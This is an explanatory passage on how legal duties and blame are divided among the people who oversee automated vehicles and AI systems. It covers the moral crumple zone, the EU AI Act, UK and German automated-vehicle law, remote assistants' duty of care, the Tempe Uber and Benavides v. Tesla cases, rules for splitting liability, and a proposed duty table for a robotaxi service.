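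New software can change how much work people have to do even if it is about as accurate as the old version. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. A company that replaced one with the other based on accuracy alone could give its reviewers a third more work or let a third more errors through. An update may also change which situations the robot asks about, and monitors who learned the old version's weaknesses may look for trouble in the wrong places.

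Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Dobbe describes Leveson's warning that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Each change can seem harmless, such as a shift that runs an hour longer or a manager who stops reviewing test results. Regular audits can catch this drift if they compare current practice with the conditions written beside each number. The company should also decide before launch which results will require a new estimate, such as an approver error rate above 7.5 percent, because the people who interpret an ambiguous result after launch may have a budget that depends on the answer.

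## Matching legal duties and blame to what each person can do

A duty reduces risk only if the person who holds it has the information, time, skill and authority to carry it out. If any of these is missing, the duty affects who is blamed after a crash but does little to prevent one.

It can be reasonable to give a person one duty but not another. A remote assistant can reasonably have a duty to answer carefully when a stationary car sends a question about a school bus, if the video is clear and "I can't tell" is an acceptable reply. A duty to prevent collisions would be unreasonable, if only because the car would hit a pedestrian before the assistant could react.

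Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list of conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs to understand the system, have the power to intervene, share the aims of the oversight, and have the self-control to act on their own judgement. The last condition matters because an employee with the authority to stop a car may not use it if they expect a reprimand for every unnecessary stop.

### The moral crumple zone

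A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept cooling the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put off repairing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, meaning errors by the operators rather than by the managers or designers.

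Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, which is a good reason to examine the logs before blaming anyone. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, though, and a few selected accidents can't show how often courts wrongly blame operators.

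The main reply is that people are more careful when they have to answer for what they do. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society. The threat of punishment can persuade a test driver to leave a phone in a bag or stay home after drinking. It is much less likely to keep attention from declining on a long watch, since attention declined even in wartime radar observers, who had strong reasons to do well.

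Blame therefore works best for choices, including a company's. If the test driver takes all the blame for a crash, a company can save a salary by removing the second person from the car and face few of the consequences if something goes wrong. Holding the driver accountable does not rule out holding the company accountable for that decision.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws now define human roles around automated systems, but many of the duties haven't taken effect yet.

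| Law | Person | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer of a high-risk system | Understand the system, and override or stop it when necessary | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | User-in-charge | Take over when the car asks | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres or deactivate the car | In force since 2021 |
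| US federal law | Remote assistant | No general federal duty | No general rule |

*The EU AI Act* comes closest to meeting the test above. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

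These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Garrigues, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. An employer that screens job applicants with AI therefore has until December 2027 to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules, so these duties won't apply directly to robotaxis.

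Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. That is unlikely to be enough, because even very experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. A requirement to measure the share of errors the overseer catches would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

The UK Act gives the person in the driver's seat, the *user-in-charge*, a narrower job. While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. They must still take over if the car issues a *transition demand*, a request for a human to drive. The car must give them enough time to respond, and must deal safely with the situation if they don't. They remain responsible throughout for other matters, such as insurance. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and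 respond to problems.

This division is sensible because it doesn't punish people for failing to notice what they were allowed to ignore. But it depends on the car detecting when it needs help, which is a weakness of any Level 3 system.

Germany's technical supervisor for self-driving cars is mostly an approver, despite the title, and doesn't have to watch continuously. The car proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the information needed to judge it, and the supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or deactivate the car. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must put itself in a low-risk state instead. German rules also set qualifications for the job, so the law covers information, skill and authority, but the time a supervisor has for each decision still depends on how many cars they serve.

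The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistants' training or workload, but individual companies can have federal obligations. Zoox, for example, told Senator Markey in a letter that it operates under an NHTSA exemption that allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, though he accepted that assistants aren't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup (Markey, 2026).

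States fill some of the gap. Zoox says its training meets a California rule. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic violations. In the Austin school bus case, the operator would seem to be Waymo rather than the assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer.

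### Does a remote assistant have a duty of care?

The companies mostly say that responsibility for safety stays with the vehicle. Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to Interiano. Nuro calls its software the only driver and operator. The industry consortium AVSC says in its guidance that remote assistance can't perform safety-critical functions such as driving.

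Aurora adds that its trucks have to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is a good safeguard for when no answer comes, but it doesn't protect against a wrong one.

Being able to reject advice helps a vehicle when it can detect the danger itself. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. In Austin, the car had no such evidence of its own against the assistant's answer.

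The companies' own staff rules also suggest that assistants' answers affect safety. Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. It also tests applicants for colour blindness, and assistants who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. Tesla departs furthest from the industry's position, since it says in its letter that assistants are responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression" and can change the car's path.

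Koopman argues that anyone whose decision changes the vehicle's behaviour has a duty to make it with care. This includes a person answering the vehicle's questions, since there would be no point in asking if the answer could make no difference. He adds that some common questions, such as whether a traffic light is red, are part of the driving task. He calls it "accountability laundering" to say that the computer is responsible, because a computer isn't a legal person and has no duty of care to other road users.

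Koopman's argument establishes that assistants have a role in safety, but influence alone doesn't put someone at fault. An assistant who studies a blurred image and gives a reasonable answer that turns out to be wrong has affected the car without being careless. Koopman allows for this by asking for reasonable care in the particular decision, and he thinks it unjust to scapegoat people whose employer has made mistakes inevitable.

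To judge whether an assistant took care, an investigator has to know what the assistant saw. May Mobility records its assistants' screens, which should help, but it doesn't keep the vehicle's raw data after a session. Chiodo and colleagues argue that frequent exchanges between human and machine make a decision easier to explain but harder to assign to either of them. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when a person answers one question about a traffic light, but harder when they work with a software agent for an hour.

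Koopman has the better argument about the duty, as long as the duty is narrow. The companies are right that an assistant isn't a driver and can't be expected to prevent collisions. Their claim that the vehicle is responsible would also be acceptable if it meant the company pays for every error, including an assistant's. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where vendors help oversee them, and an injured cyclist shouldn't have to find out which firm employed the assistant involved.

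### The driver in Tempe

After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, only the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided how much attention a lone test driver can be expected to sustain, and no appeal court has ruled on the question.

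Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She chose to watch a television show instead of the road, and the threat of punishment might have changed that choice. But Uber had made choices too, including leaving her alone in the car. Uber settled privately with members of Elaine Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least influence over how the testing worked.

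### The Benavides verdict

In the Miami case over the death of a bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a restriction on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) that these safeguards weren't standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. They also warn that large awards will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features.

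The argument is fairly strong for braking, since a driver who presses the accelerator normally expects the car to accelerate. It is weaker for the other two safeguards. General Motors' Super Cruise had combined a driver-facing camera with a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, the driver might not have trusted the car enough to reach for his phone. Nobody can be certain of that, but juries have to decide such questions.

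Of the $243 million award, $200 million was punitive, meant to punish Tesla and deter similar conduct. The remaining $42.6 million was Tesla's share of the compensation, which the news site Parameter breaks down into $19.5 million and $23.1 million. If Tesla's share was 33 percent of the full loss, that loss came to about $129 million.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. As of its latest update, in July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The appeals court could uphold the award, reduce the punitive damages or throw out the whole verdict, so other manufacturers can't yet treat the case as settled law.

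Few similar cases reach a jury. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled one case in September over a fatal crash into a fire engine and another in June over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving. Settlements can compensate families sooner, but when the terms are confidential, other companies and drivers learn little about what the law requires of them.

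### Who pays a third party when fault is split

An injured pedestrian can lose money because two parties share the blame. Suppose the loss is $1 million, and a court finds the driver 67 percent at fault and the carmaker 33 percent. The driver has no savings and $100,000 of insurance.

Under *several liability*, the general rule in Florida, each party owes only its own share. The pedestrian gets $330,000 from the carmaker and $100,000 from the driver's insurer, and does not recover the other $570,000. Under *joint and several liability*, either party can be held liable for the whole amount. The pedestrian collects $1 million from the carmaker, which can then try to recover part of it from the driver. Joint and several liability therefore puts the risk of an insolvent driver on the carmaker, which can insure against it.

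The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses the second approach for defective products. If a defect and another person's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, as it did under the 1985 directive. The new directive makes clear that software counts as a product and that a manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update. It also covers the destruction of personal data, but not of data used for work.

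The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive makes this proof easier by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules matter to a pedestrian because the car's logs belong to the company.

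EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Cars already on the road will remain under the older rules for years. A careless answer from a human assistant isn't obviously a defect in the car, so the victim may have to rely on national law. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as when a loan applicant loses money because of a wrong credit score. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

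Traffic law can make compensation easier to get. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle generally has to compensate people it injures even if the keeper did nothing wrong, up to €10 million per accident when automated driving caused the harm. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. Under both laws, the pedestrian avoids most of the argument about software and staff. Koopman wants the same result, with the companies deciding among themselves who pays.

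### A duty table for a robotaxi service

The table applies the test to a robotaxi company that still uses test drivers in some of its cars. The duties in it are proposals, not the law of any one country. In every row, the company compensates injured outsiders first and settles with its staff, suppliers and insurers afterwards. The last column lists who else is accountable, and for what.

| Person | Duty | Means to perform it | Who answers if it fails |
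|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver (monitor) | Watch the road and take over in time | Full controls, short watches, a gaze camera that managers review | The driver for choosing to look away; managers for long watches or ignored footage |
| Remote assistant (approver) | Answer with care, or say that the picture is unclear | Clear video, training for that question, a car that waits safely | The assistant for recklessness; managers for poor images, training or workload |
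| Fleet manager (supervisor) | Keep the number of cars within what staff can handle | Live waiting times, authority to withdraw cars | The manager for ignoring the figures; directors if they overruled a withdrawal |
| Depot technician (maintainer) | Find listed faults before a car leaves | Test equipment, enough time, authority to hold a car back | The technician for skipped checks; managers for rushed ones |
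| Software developer | Make the car ask when unsure and stop safely without an answer | Crash and near-miss data, authority to delay a release | The developer's company, as manufacturer |
| Passenger (end user) | Keep the doors shut and leave the equipment alone | Simple instructions, a button that reaches staff | The passenger only for deliberate interference |
| Pedestrian (third party) | None beyond ordinary traffic rules | A visible phone number for reporting trouble | The company if the car or its staff fail |

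The column of means is the one to check when conditions change. Suppose the company doubles the number of cars per assistant, and managers start to criticise anyone who takes more than ten seconds to answer. The assistant's duty is worded as before, but it now fails the test on time, and saying "I can't tell" has become risky. If a hurried assistant then misreads a stop arm, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set the target. The company can give assistants enough time again by withdrawing cars or hiring more staff. If it does neither, it should stop asking assistants this question and have the car wait until the bus has gone.
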